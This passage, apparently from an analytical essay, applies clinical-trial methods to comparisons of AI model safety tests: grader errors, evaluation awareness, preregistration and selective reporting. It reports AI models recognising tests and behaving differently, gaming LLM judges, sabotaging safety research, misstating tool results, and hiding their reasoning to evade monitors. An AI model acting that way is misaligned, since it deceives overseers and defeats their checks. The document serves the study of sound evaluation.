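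p_old − p_new = (Se + Sp − 1) × (f_old − f_new).

A grader is better than chance if its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. If such a grader makes errors at the same rates for both model versions, those errors shrink the measured absolute risk reduction but can't reverse it, so a real improvement looks smaller than it is.

Differential misclassification means that the grader's errors depend on which version it is grading. It can show an improvement where there is none or hide a decline. In the 2012 study, for example, unblinded assessors overlooked more failures on the new treatment. Training a model can cause the same problem with an LLM judge. If a lab rewards its new version for answers that the judge approves of, the model may learn to write bad answers that the judge passes. The old version hasn't had that training, so the judge will catch more of its failures.

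### The 34 flags and the 73

OpenAI's deployment simulation shows how much can depend on this. Its monitor gave Astra 34 severe flags and Sol 73 on the same 54,218 tasks. Ignoring false alarms, each count is the true number of cases multiplied by the monitor's sensitivity for that version, so

34 / 73 = (true cases for Astra / true cases for Sol) × (Se for Astra / Se for Sol).

The left side is 0.47. If the share of misconduct the monitor caught was 0.47 times as large for Astra as for Sol, the two versions misbehaved equally often. For example, this would be true if it caught 90% of Sol's cases and 42% of Astra's.

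| Monitor's sensitivity for Astra, relative to Sol | True reduction in severe cases |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 53% |
| 0.90 | 48% |
| 0.75 | 38% |
| 0.60 | 22% |
| 0.47 | 0% |
| 0.40 | 16% increase |

The monitor's sensitivity may well differ between the versions, because it judged them by their written reasoning, which OpenAI reports has become less revealing in Astra. A modest difference would leave most of the improvement intact, and the monitor would have to miss much more of Astra's misconduct to erase it. OpenAI could narrow the uncertainty by publishing the monitor's sensitivity for each version. It could estimate this by running the monitor on known cases of misconduct by each version, or by having a second grader judge the simulated turns by the models' actions alone. Checking a random sample by hand would be less practical, because if about one turn in 1,000 contains severe misconduct,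 reviewers would have to read 100,000 turns to find 100 cases.

False alarms could bias the result in the opposite direction, since they can outnumber real cases when misconduct is this rare. If the monitor correctly passed 99.95% of acceptable turns, it would raise about 27 false alarms for each version. If it also missed no real cases, Astra would have 7 and Sol 46, and the true reduction would be 85% instead of 53%. Outside synthetic tests, every flag the monitor has raised at the highest severity level was a false positive.

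### Correcting for the grader's errors

Labs don't have to take a judge's raw count at face value. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. People first grade a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. The lab uses this calibration sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and then solves the earlier equation for the true rate:

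f = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The invented lab's judge flagged 4% of the old version's answers and 2% of the new version's. The corrected rates depend on what the calibration sample shows:

| What the judge does | Old version | New version | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 4.0% | 2.0% | 50% |
| Catches 80% of failures in both versions and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers | 3.8% | 1.3% | 67% |
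| Does the same for the old version, but catches only 40% of the new version's failures | 3.8% | 2.6% | 32% |

The confidence interval has to reflect the size of the calibration sample as well as the number of test answers. In a simple form, the variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − f)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + f² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where n is the number of test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of acceptable answers and failures in the calibration sample. Suppose the lab's calibration sample has 500 acceptable answers and 100 failures. The interval for the old version widens from 2.8%–5.2% to about 1.9%–5.7%. Uncertainty about false alarms adds far more to this than uncertainty about missed failures, because acceptable answers are so much more common. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small sample and using it to decide how many more answers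 of each kind people should grade.

A lab might be tempted to calibrate the judge once and use the same correction for both versions. This works if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is a failure, not on which version wrote it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly it can go wrong otherwise. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known answers, and a third model, Mistral Large, judged them. The judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's:

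| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared correction | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model, same formula | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Separate correction by a more stable method | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much worse while still giving an interval that excluded zero. PPI++, the more stable method, starts from the human grades for each model and refines them with the judge's verdicts, giving the verdicts less weight when the judge is inaccurate. It put the right model ahead but exaggerated the difference. On mathematics questions, where the judge was better and the models were practically tied, PPI++ estimated a difference of −0.9 points, with an interval that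 included zero.

A lab should therefore have people grade a separate sample from each version. Fiedler also recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each version, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim if they are low or clearly differ between versions. A formula can't correct the results of a judge that can barely tell good answers from bad ones.

### Rechecking only the losses

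Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro describes a manual review of losses, meaning results that counted against the new model. This is a sensible way to look for serious problems before a release, but it corrects the comparison in only one direction, because reviewers can overturn the automated grader's verdict only when it went against the new model.

Suppose a lab tests two equally safe versions of a model on 1,000 prompts, and the judge flags 100 answers from each. It flags both versions on 40 prompts, only the old one on 60, and only the new one on another 60. In each group of 60, 18 flags are false alarms. If the lab reviews only the 60 prompts where the new version alone was flagged and removes the false alarms, the new version has 82 failures and the old one still has 100. The new version then wrongly appears to have 18% fewer failures. If reviewers also dismiss failures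 they consider minor, the false improvement grows.

Gains need the same review because, when the judge flagged only the old version's answer to a prompt, it may have raised a false alarm or missed a failure by the new version. In the example, reviewing the old version's 60 flags as well would leave both versions with 82. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the answers the judge passed from each version, since rereading only flagged answers can't uncover failures the judge missed.

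Trials have a similar problem with committees that recheck outcomes. A committee may examine only the heart attacks that unblinded doctors reported and never see those they missed. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded such trials from their study, partly for this reason and partly because the committee often knows the first assessor's verdict. A lab can avoid both problems by giving its reviewers the answers from all the prompts on which the versions differed, in random order and without the version names or the judge's decisions.

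## What if the model can tell that it is being tested?

Blinding the grader doesn't stop the model from reacting to the test. People in clinical trials also react to being watched, so a patient who knows that a nurse will count her leftover pills may take them more regularly. Researchers watch both arms equally, so this effect mostly cancels out of the comparison, although both treatments may look better than they will in ordinary use. The effect of knowing which treatment one received doesn't cancel out, because a patient who knows that he got the new painkiller may report less pain simply because he expects it to work. Trials therefore blind patients where they can.

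The nearest counterpart in model testing is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It resembles being watched, except that a lab can't assume it affects both versions equally. If a version recognises a share a of its tests, its measured failure rate is

p = (1 − a) × f_real + a × f_test,

where f_real is its failure rate when it treats a task as real, and f_test is its rate when it recognises a test. Suppose two versions both fail on 10% of the tasks they treat as real and never fail on a test they recognise. They are equally safe in real use. But if the old version recognises 20% of its tests and the new one 60%, the measured rates are 8% and 4%, and the lab announces that it has halved the failure rate.

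A model may also behave worse in a test than in real use, because it may be less careful if it thinks its surroundings are simulated. In UK AISI's simulated hacking tests, described in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, the model often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked outside targets only when it had correctly worked out that they were fake, the attacks would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour on the real internet. UK AISI doesn't yet know whether that happened. It adds that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their real surroundings as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits.

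### How often models mention a test

Labs usually measure awareness by having another model search the written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The rates differ widely between tests:

| Test | New version | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deployment simulation | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% |
| Apollo Research, second-highest effort | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% | GPT-5.5: 27.7% |
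| Apollo Research, highest effort | GPT-6 Astra: 50.6% | Not given |
| UK AISI, chance to sabotage safety research | Claude Opus 5: 9.8% | Not given |
| UK AISI, sabotage already under way | Claude Opus 5: 2.8% | Not given |

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. It concluded that, because Astra was so often aware of being tested and the time was so short, low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Apollo couldn't see Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness with that of GPT-5.5. But one of its misconduct results, on falsified data, compares Astra with Sol, and readers can't tell whether Astra recognised that test more often than Sol did.

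In the deployment simulation, where both versions redid recorded coding tasks, Astra mentioned being tested over three times as often as Sol. Such remarks also appeared in the original traffic, at a rate of 0.76%, so some must be false alarms about real work. Astra's rate was nearly 13 times as high, so the simulation apparently gave it further grounds for suspicion, although the original traffic isn't a clean baseline because several models produced it. The gap was smaller for an earlier model, GPT-5.2. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured its awareness of being tested in three ways, and on each measure the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ChatGPT conversations.

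If Astra and Sol always mentioned a test when they recognised one, and never misbehaved after doing so, the gap between 9.6% and 2.8% would create a false reduction in severe flags of about 7%. The measured reduction was 53%. To explain all of it, Astra would need to have recognised the simulation in about 55% of its runs. This estimate assumes that recognition is equally likely in every task, which may be wrong. Only 39 severe flags separate the two versions, so recognition in 39 of the 54,218 tasks would be enough if Astra would otherwise have received a severe flag in each of them.

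### Recognition that the model doesn't mention

Claude Opus 5 is a good example of why the rate of such remarks can mislead. In Anthropic's automated audit, it mentioned being tested less than Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 did, for reasons the company couldn't identify. A reader might conclude that Opus 5 was worse at recognising tests. UK AISI found the opposite when it showed models pairs of real records and synthetic copies and asked them to tell the two apart:

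| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95% |

A model may be able to recognise a test when asked and still not consider the possibility during ordinary work. Williams and colleagues measured both in GPT-5.2. When asked directly, the model classified at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Without being asked, it mentioned being tested in only 1.2% of runs in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another. The true rate of recognition during a test presumably lies between the rate at which a model mentions being tested and the rate at which it detects tests when asked, which is a very wide range.

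Researchers can narrow the range by examining the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports one such analysis. In that analysis, the model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, and another 6.5% showed signs of awareness only in the activations. A further 9.4% were unclear. Even without the unclear turns, searching the text alone would have caught only about one case in seven.

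Anthropic describes a case in which an early snapshot of Opus 5 was auditing expenses and reported a total that counted one receipt twice because it broke several overlapping rules. Nothing in the prompt or the visible reasoning mentioned grading, but a tool that translates activations into short descriptions produced phrases such as "maybe the grader is lenient" at the point where the model decided what to report. These translations can be wrong, but Anthropic also reports in its Mythos 5 card that awareness of being tested is "not always verbalized".

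Test awareness affects safety results only if it changes behaviour, and there is less evidence about whether it does. In its card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned tests significantly more than its predecessors, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. Sonnet 5 also did better than Sonnet 4.6 on misuse and risky behaviour. If the effects are modest, most of that improvement is real. UK AISI found that Opus 5 carried on sabotaging safety research in 2 of 1,482 runs (0.1%), compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.8, but it can't rule out that Opus 5 silently recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

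### Dropping the tasks on which either version mentioned a test

OpenAI checked its simulation result by dropping every task on which it found signs of test awareness in either version's reasoning. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. The gap should have narrowed if much of Astra's advantage had come from runs in which its reasoning mentioned a test.

The increase from 53% to 57% means little, since removing three of Astra's 34 flags and one of Sol's 73 would produce it. But it implies that Astra received at least about three severe flags on the dropped tasks. OpenAI must have dropped between 5,200 and 6,700 tasks, depending on how often both versions mentioned a test on the same task. At Astra's overall rate, we would expect three or four flags on that many tasks. So there is no sign that Astra behaved better on the dropped tasks, though three flags are far too few to be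 sure.

Trial statisticians distrust exclusions of this kind for the same reason they distrust per-protocol analyses. If a new drug makes frail patients sick and they stop taking it, the patients left in its arm are sturdier than those on the old drug. Any exclusion based on an event after assignment carries this risk, because the treatment may have caused the event. A model's awareness that it is being tested also arises after the lab has assigned the task to a version, and it depends on the version.

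OpenAI's check avoids the crudest form of the problem by dropping the whole task, including the other version's run. To illustrate, the invented lab gives two equally safe versions 1,000 tasks. In real use, both would overstep on the same 100. The old version never recognises the test, but the new one recognises it on 200 tasks and behaves well on all of them, including 60 on which it would otherwise have overstepped.

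| What the lab counts | Old version | New version | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 | 60% |
| All runs except the new version's aware ones | 100 of 1,000 | 40 of 800 | 50% |
| Only tasks on which neither version was aware | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 | 0% |
| The same, if the new version mentions only half of its recognitions | 70 of 900 | 40 of 900 | 43% |

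Dropping the task for both versions gives the right answer in the third row. The fourth row assumes that the new version mentions the test on only 100 of the 200 tasks, including 30 of the 60 that matter. The lab can't identify the other 100, so most of the false improvement remains. OpenAI's check has this weakness, which may be worse for Astra than for Sol because Astra's written reasoning is less revealing.

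Even the third row is right only because recognition depended on the task. Recognition may also depend on how a particular run goes. If the new version tends to recognise a test when it reasons at length, and long reasoning also makes it more careful, dropping the runs where it recognised the test leaves those with shorter reasoning and makes it look worse than it is. If it misbehaves after concluding that the scenario isn't real, dropping those runs removes some of its failures and makes it look better.

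In ICH's terms, OpenAI's check is close to a principal stratum strategy, since it covers only the tasks on which the event didn't occur for either version. Users would rather know how each version would behave if it took every task as real, which is a hypothetical question. The two answers can differ if the tasks that look most like tests are also the most dangerous.

### Can a judge spot the simulation?

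Another approach is to make the test so realistic that the model has little to recognise. In OpenAI's realism test, Sol mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI considers this better evidence about awareness than the comparison with the 0.76% figure from the original traffic.

Sol's average accuracy of 57.4% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but it could include some pairs that were easy to tell apart. Sol would get the same score if it identified the simulation with certainty in about 15% of pairs and guessed on the rest. However, Sol could compare the simulated run with a real one, which a model under test can't do. It may also have noticed differences in style between Astra and the models that produced the original runs, which aren't flaws in the simulation. The test would be more informative with Astra as the judge,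 because a newer model may notice flaws that Sol missed.

The quality of the simulated tools makes a large difference to realism. When Williams and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-5.5, the judge initially mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The share rose to 49.5% after they gave the model simulating the tools more resources, including the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They had tuned the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the share may fall again with new models or tasks.

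### Comparing the forecast with real use

A realistic test can still give wrong results, and the surest way to find out is to check them against the model's behavior after release. Williams and colleagues did this for three GPT-5 releases in ChatGPT. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one version to the next. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's hard prompts, chosen because earlier models had failed on them, predicted it correctly in 7, and three of the six misses were ties.

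Predicting the size of a rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay where it had been with GPT-5.2. Two kinds of misbehaviour show how good and how bad a forecast can be:

| Cases per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
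| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The problem became three times as common, as the first forecast predicted. Anyone who relied on the second would have reported an 85% improvement. Williams and colleagues attribute the second forecast's error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, not to the model's awareness of being tested. A test can therefore mislead even when the model doesn't recognise it as a test.

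Labs should publish such checks, along with both versions' rates of test awareness. They should report these rates separately for each test, because OpenAI found that Astra reasoned about grading and monitoring more than Sol in some settings and less in others. The two versions' rates are comparable only if the lab uses the same tasks, effort setting and detector for both. Anthropic came close to this when it gave Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 the same coding tasks and used the same judge to look for remarks about a grader in their reasoning, finding similar rates.

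The lab should also report each version's failures separately for runs with and without signs of awareness, with the number of runs behind each figure. Readers could then see whether awareness was associated with better or worse behaviour. To find out whether awareness causes the difference, the lab could choose half of the runs at random and tell the model in those runs that it is being tested.

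OpenAI could compare its forecast for Astra with real use, since it already monitors all of Astra's work with tools. Real rates could differ from the simulated ones just because staff give the newer model harder work. OpenAI could avoid this bias by assigning incoming tasks to Astra or Sol at random for a few weeks, as in an ordinary randomised trial.

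## Were the outcomes fixed in advance, and are all of them reported?

A lab can run all its tests fairly and still mislead readers by choosing which results to publish. Medical researchers call one form of this outcome switching. For example, researchers might plan to count strokes, find no difference between two drugs, and publish a paper reporting that blood pressure fell instead. The blood pressure readings may be accurate, but readers can't see that the researchers picked them from many measurements because they came out well.

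Luck will often supply one. Suppose a new version is exactly as safe as the old one, and the lab compares them on 20 independent tests. If each test has a 5% chance of showing a false improvement, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If two model versions are equally safe and a lab compares them on 50 independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of finding at least one false difference is 92%. Statisticians usually split the 5% between false improvements and false declines, so the chance of at least one false improvement in 20 tests is about 40%. Real tests overlap, which lowers these figures somewhat, but a lab with a long list of tests should still expect a lucky result or two.

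Researchers who run many tests have two standard ways to limit false improvements. They can name one primary endpoint in advance and rest their conclusion on it, or they can set a stricter significance threshold for every test. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each must meet 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false improvement below 5%. These methods fail if the lab picks its primary endpoint after seeing the results or leaves some tests out of the count.

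### What registration changed in medicine

A 1997 US law created the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and a few years later many major journals began requiring trials to be registered before they start.

Someone still has to compare the registered plan with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. Researchers also added 365 new outcomes without disclosing that these were unplanned. Counting only undeclared changes, 58 trials (87%) had at least one discrepancy, although all five journals were listed as endorsers of CONSORT.

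The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Editors at one journal objected that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship", because plans can be wrong. That is a reason to declare changes, which the team allowed. Two journals said they lacked space for every planned outcome, yet the papers added an average of 5.4 undeclared new ones.

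The researchers who had run the trials made a better objection, that the team counted each time point as a separate outcome. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) discuss it in a second paper titled *COMPare*. One trial that measured depression and anxiety on several dates accounted for 21 of the unplanned outcomes. CONSORT supports the strict count, since authors could otherwise pick the most flattering date, but the 365 new outcomes therefore include many repeated measurements. The audit also didn't measure how far the changes altered any conclusion. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review that comes closer to measuring this, in which outcome switching favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials examined.

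Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large heart trials funded by a US government institute:

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |

Registration may not explain the drop. Ordinary heart care improved over the same decades, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit, and the institute was more involved in running the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin accept that their data can't establish a cause. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* adds to the doubt, since it found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones.

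Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 registered trials showed a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the primary one, a figure that doesn't depend on comparing the two periods. Without a registered primary outcome, the trial investigators could have led with that result, and almost half of the later trials might have looked like successes.

### How a lab's tests change between releases

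A lab's tests also change from one release to the next, often for good reasons.

| Change | When it is sound | What readers need |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a test along with the new version | The lab froze the test before seeing either version's results | The date, the models used to develop the test, and how many other new tests the lab dropped |
| Retiring a test | Recent versions all score near the maximum | One last result for both versions |
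| Revising a grader or policy | The lab regrades both versions | The old version's score under the old and new rules |
| Choosing among checkpoints or effort settings | The published score comes from fresh prompts | How many the lab tried, and which one each test used |
| Merging categories into one score | The lab chose the combination in advance | Each version's count in every category |

OpenAI built its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra after training the model, which kept the tests out of the training data. But its staff could observe Astra's behavior while designing them, much as a drug company could observe patients if it chose its endpoint after treating the first ones. The tests are still sound if OpenAI fixed every detail before running either version on them. OpenAI discloses that it built the tests after training, but not whether anyone had seen results before the tests were final,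 or whether it built other tests that it left out.

OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had saturated them. A saturated test can't show much improvement, but it can still show a decline. If Sol scored 99% and Astra 90%, for example, readers would no longer see the drop. OpenAI handled its biology tests better. It retired two tests of biological design and added three new ones, but reported the retired tests a final time. It also reported results for all four variants of HealthBench, though it considers the newest more informative.

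Changes to graders do little harm if the lab applies them to both versions. OpenAI's monitor now tracks 11 categories of misalignment instead of 6, which could produce more flags for the same behaviour. That would spoil a comparison with an older card, but not the comparison in the deployment simulation, where the same monitor graded Sol and Astra. When OpenAI updated five alignment tests later in September, it published new scores for Astra and the other models. Readers can compare Sol's scores before and after the update to see how much the tests had changed.

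The card's dated change log doesn't preserve what OpenAI replaced. On 22 September the company corrected Astra's HealthBench scores, but the log doesn't list the old ones. OpenAI's launch post gives 63.4 for HealthBench Professional and the card now gives 64.7, so the correction apparently raised that score by 1.3 points. On 9 September, while revising the section on how models reason about being graded or monitored, OpenAI removed "a previous metric comparison plot to reduce confusion". The plot may well have been confusing, but the log doesn't describe it, so later readers can't tell what it showed. Keeping earlier editions of the card online would fix both problems.

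### When one total hides a worse category

Medical trials often combine several events in one endpoint because each is rare. This can hide a serious result. The primary outcome in one arm of ACCORD, a diabetes project, combined heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin classify the result on that outcome as null, but the treatment significantly increased deaths from all causes.

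The same could happen with the invented lab's failures. Suppose the old version's 40 failures were 38 insults and 2 sets of instructions for making a weapon, while the new version's 20 failures were 14 insults and 6 sets of instructions. Total failures would have halved even though the dangerous ones tripled.

OpenAI avoids this in its simulated workplace tests by giving an overall rate and a rate for each of seven kinds of harm. Its text on the deployment simulation is less complete. GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper model that followed Astra, had 42 severe flags, 36% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 66. OpenAI notes that milder flags for exfiltration (sending data where it shouldn't go) increased, but doesn't give the numbers there.

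### The best of ten checkpoints

By the end of training, a lab usually has several candidate models. Releasing the one that scored best in safety tests is sensible, but its score is partly due to luck.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. They found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

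To measure the effect of chance, the team entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. A gap that size is unsurprising, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. Still, a company that could keep the higher score and withdraw the lower would have gained four places without improving the model. Two slightly different checkpoints of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

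Safety scores work the same way. Suppose the invented lab has ten checkpoints, each with a true failure rate of 4%, and tests each on its own 1,000 prompts. The measured rates will typically differ from 4% by about 0.6 points, and the lowest of the ten will average about 3.1%. If the lab publishes that figure beside 4% for the old version, it will report a reduction of nearly a quarter even though the new version is no safer. The effect is smaller if all ten checkpoints answer the same prompts, because they then tend to fail on the same ones. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts removes the effect of picking the lowest score, so its expected failure rate returns to 4%.

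Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and limit how many variants a company can test at once. A lab's internal testing doesn't need such a limit, but its system card should state how many candidates the lab tested and which checkpoint produced each result. In the Astra card, for example, Apollo Research tested a near-final model, and Gray Swan tested one with safeguards enabled.

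### Registering a plan with PREP-Eval

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, set out a protocol for planning, registering and reporting AI evaluations. It has six phases, and the team registers its plan at the end of the third, before the main data collection. A version comparison could follow it like this:

| Phase | What PREP-Eval asks for | What the invented lab would do |
|---|---|---|
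| 1. Goals | The purpose, and what would count as success | Ask whether the new version breaks the policy less often than the July build of the old one |
| 2. Design | The methods and the analysis, with reasons | Fix 1,000 prompts, the policy, the grader and the formula for the difference |
| 3. Plan | A project plan, registered with a time stamp | Lodge it before anyone runs the new version on those prompts |
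| 4. Data | A pilot, then the full run | Try 50 spare prompts and record any change to the grader's instructions |
| 5. Analysis | A first look at the data, then the planned analysis | Give the planned comparison first and mark anything else as unplanned |
| 6. Conclusions | A final report that explains every deviation | Add the results for all registered endpoints to the registration |

A weakness of the fifth phase is that teams may adjust their analysis plan after a first look at the data, which is when outcome switching happens. They must explain the change in the final report, but a stricter lab would also forbid any change to the primary endpoint at that point. Carro and colleagues intend the protocol especially for small and medium-sized teams without established procedures. One of their worked examples, a choice between two face-recognition systems, is close to a version comparison.

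Experiments on language models need more detail than a general protocol provides. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template for specifying the exact model identifier, every prompt word for word, the rules for retries and refusals, and the number of prompts the team tried beforehand. To show why these details matter, Vaccaro simulated an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other settings. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as proof that the finding was robust.

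Some teams already work to this standard. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), researchers locked their predictions, pass marks, prompts and judging scripts in a file before generating any data. Their software also stopped if a provider returned a model version other than the one they had named.

### Exploration, fast releases and secret prompts

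Labs could object that safety testing has to be exploratory. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, can't list in advance the failures they hope to discover. OpenAI built its honeypot test only after agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and nobody would want it to wait for a registered plan. Vaccaro recommends reporting such results as exploratory and confirming them in a registered follow-up. OpenAI could have left the honeypot test unchanged after Astra's release and treated GPT-6 Sol, which came out three weeks later, as the confirmation. GPT-6 Sol didn't attack the honeypot either, but OpenAI had slightly updated the test in the meantime.

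Another objection to preregistration is that new models are released too quickly. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes using these frequent releases. Researchers settle their method on current models, register it, and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so they can't have tuned the method to that model. Based on the release dates of the 20 models in the study, from four companies, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of about 10 days for the next one.

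The team tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find, one of which was detecting AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020. When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on the other. In a run the team had registered, 6 of 7 false effects disappeared.

Part of this success is probably due to lucky results failing to repeat. On the second task, a result of 53% counted as a false effect when the true value was 50%. With 100 items, chance gives 53% or more about 31% of the time, so roughly 69% of purely lucky results would fall below 53% on a fresh run. Thomas and colleagues found 73%. The method still protects readers, since a lucky result is as misleading as a deliberately tuned one, but they may learn little from it about differences between models.

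A lab can adapt trial registration to successive model versions by keeping a rolling plan. It registers its tests, graders and primary endpoint once, and can amend them for the next version only before that version has produced results. It adds new tests as secondary endpoints and drops old ones after reporting both together one last time. Registration stops the lab from choosing tests after seeing the results. But unlike outside researchers, the lab trains the next model itself, so it could still train that model to pass the registered tests.

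For that reason labs need to keep some prompts secret, but they can still commit publicly to a plan. A lab can put its prompts and grading instructions in a file and publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Nobody can work out the prompts from the code, but changing even one letter of the file gives a different code. An auditor who later receives the file can recalculate the code and confirm that the lab hasn't altered anything. The lab should number its hashes and account for all of them. Otherwise it could publish hashes for twenty files and reveal only the file with the best results.

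A lab can instead leave a sealed copy of its plan with an outsider. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, gives full credit only to reports that state whether the lab had registered in advance, publicly or with a credible third party, how it would interpret the results. It also calls for reports to state what results would have changed the lab's conclusion. For example, a lab might promise to call a version safer only if severe flags fall by at least a quarter, so a smaller drop would rule out that claim.

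A dishonest lab could still run its tests in private and then register the plan that worked. Vaccaro concedes this but argues that a dated record at least makes lying riskier. Vaccaro also disagrees with economists who see little point in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, arguing that a fixed plan matters more when people can easily keep trying until they get a good result. A lab's computer logs would show when each test first ran, and an auditor could compare those dates with the registration.

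### Reporting what got worse

A plan protects readers only if researchers report the results for every endpoint, including the bad ones. Drug trials have a separate checklist for reporting harms, an extension called CONSORT Harms. Researchers following it should define the harms they looked for, explain how they looked, give the number of people harmed in each group, and discuss benefits and harms in a balanced way. How they looked matters because researchers who question every patient will find more side effects than those who wait for complaints. Similarly, a planned test of an AI model checks every run for one kind of failure, while an incident report depends on somebody noticing the failure.

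A summary can also leave out harms that appear in the results. Researchers call reporting "spin" when it makes a treatment look better than the results justify, even if no one meant to mislead. Typically, the abstract opens with a favourable secondary outcome when the primary outcome showed no benefit. Many doctors read only the abstract, just as many customers read only the launch post for an AI model.

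OpenAI's summaries of Astra are better, but they still have this problem. Its safety overview makes seven main points, and the fifth is that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Its launch post begins by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and mentions monitoring only near the end, where it describes the decline as "based on tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring". The system card also reports tests in which OpenAI didn't ask the models to hide anything. At most lengths, Astra's written reasoning still revealed less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did. A monitor that could see both the reasoning and the actions also generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, and only a monitor restricted to actions did better.

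The tests that probe a model's ability to hide its reasoning show large changes:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about the style or content of its reasoning (medium-length reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability, in UK AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Monitor notices deliberate wrong answers when the model has instructions to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
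| Length of maths problem it can solve without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

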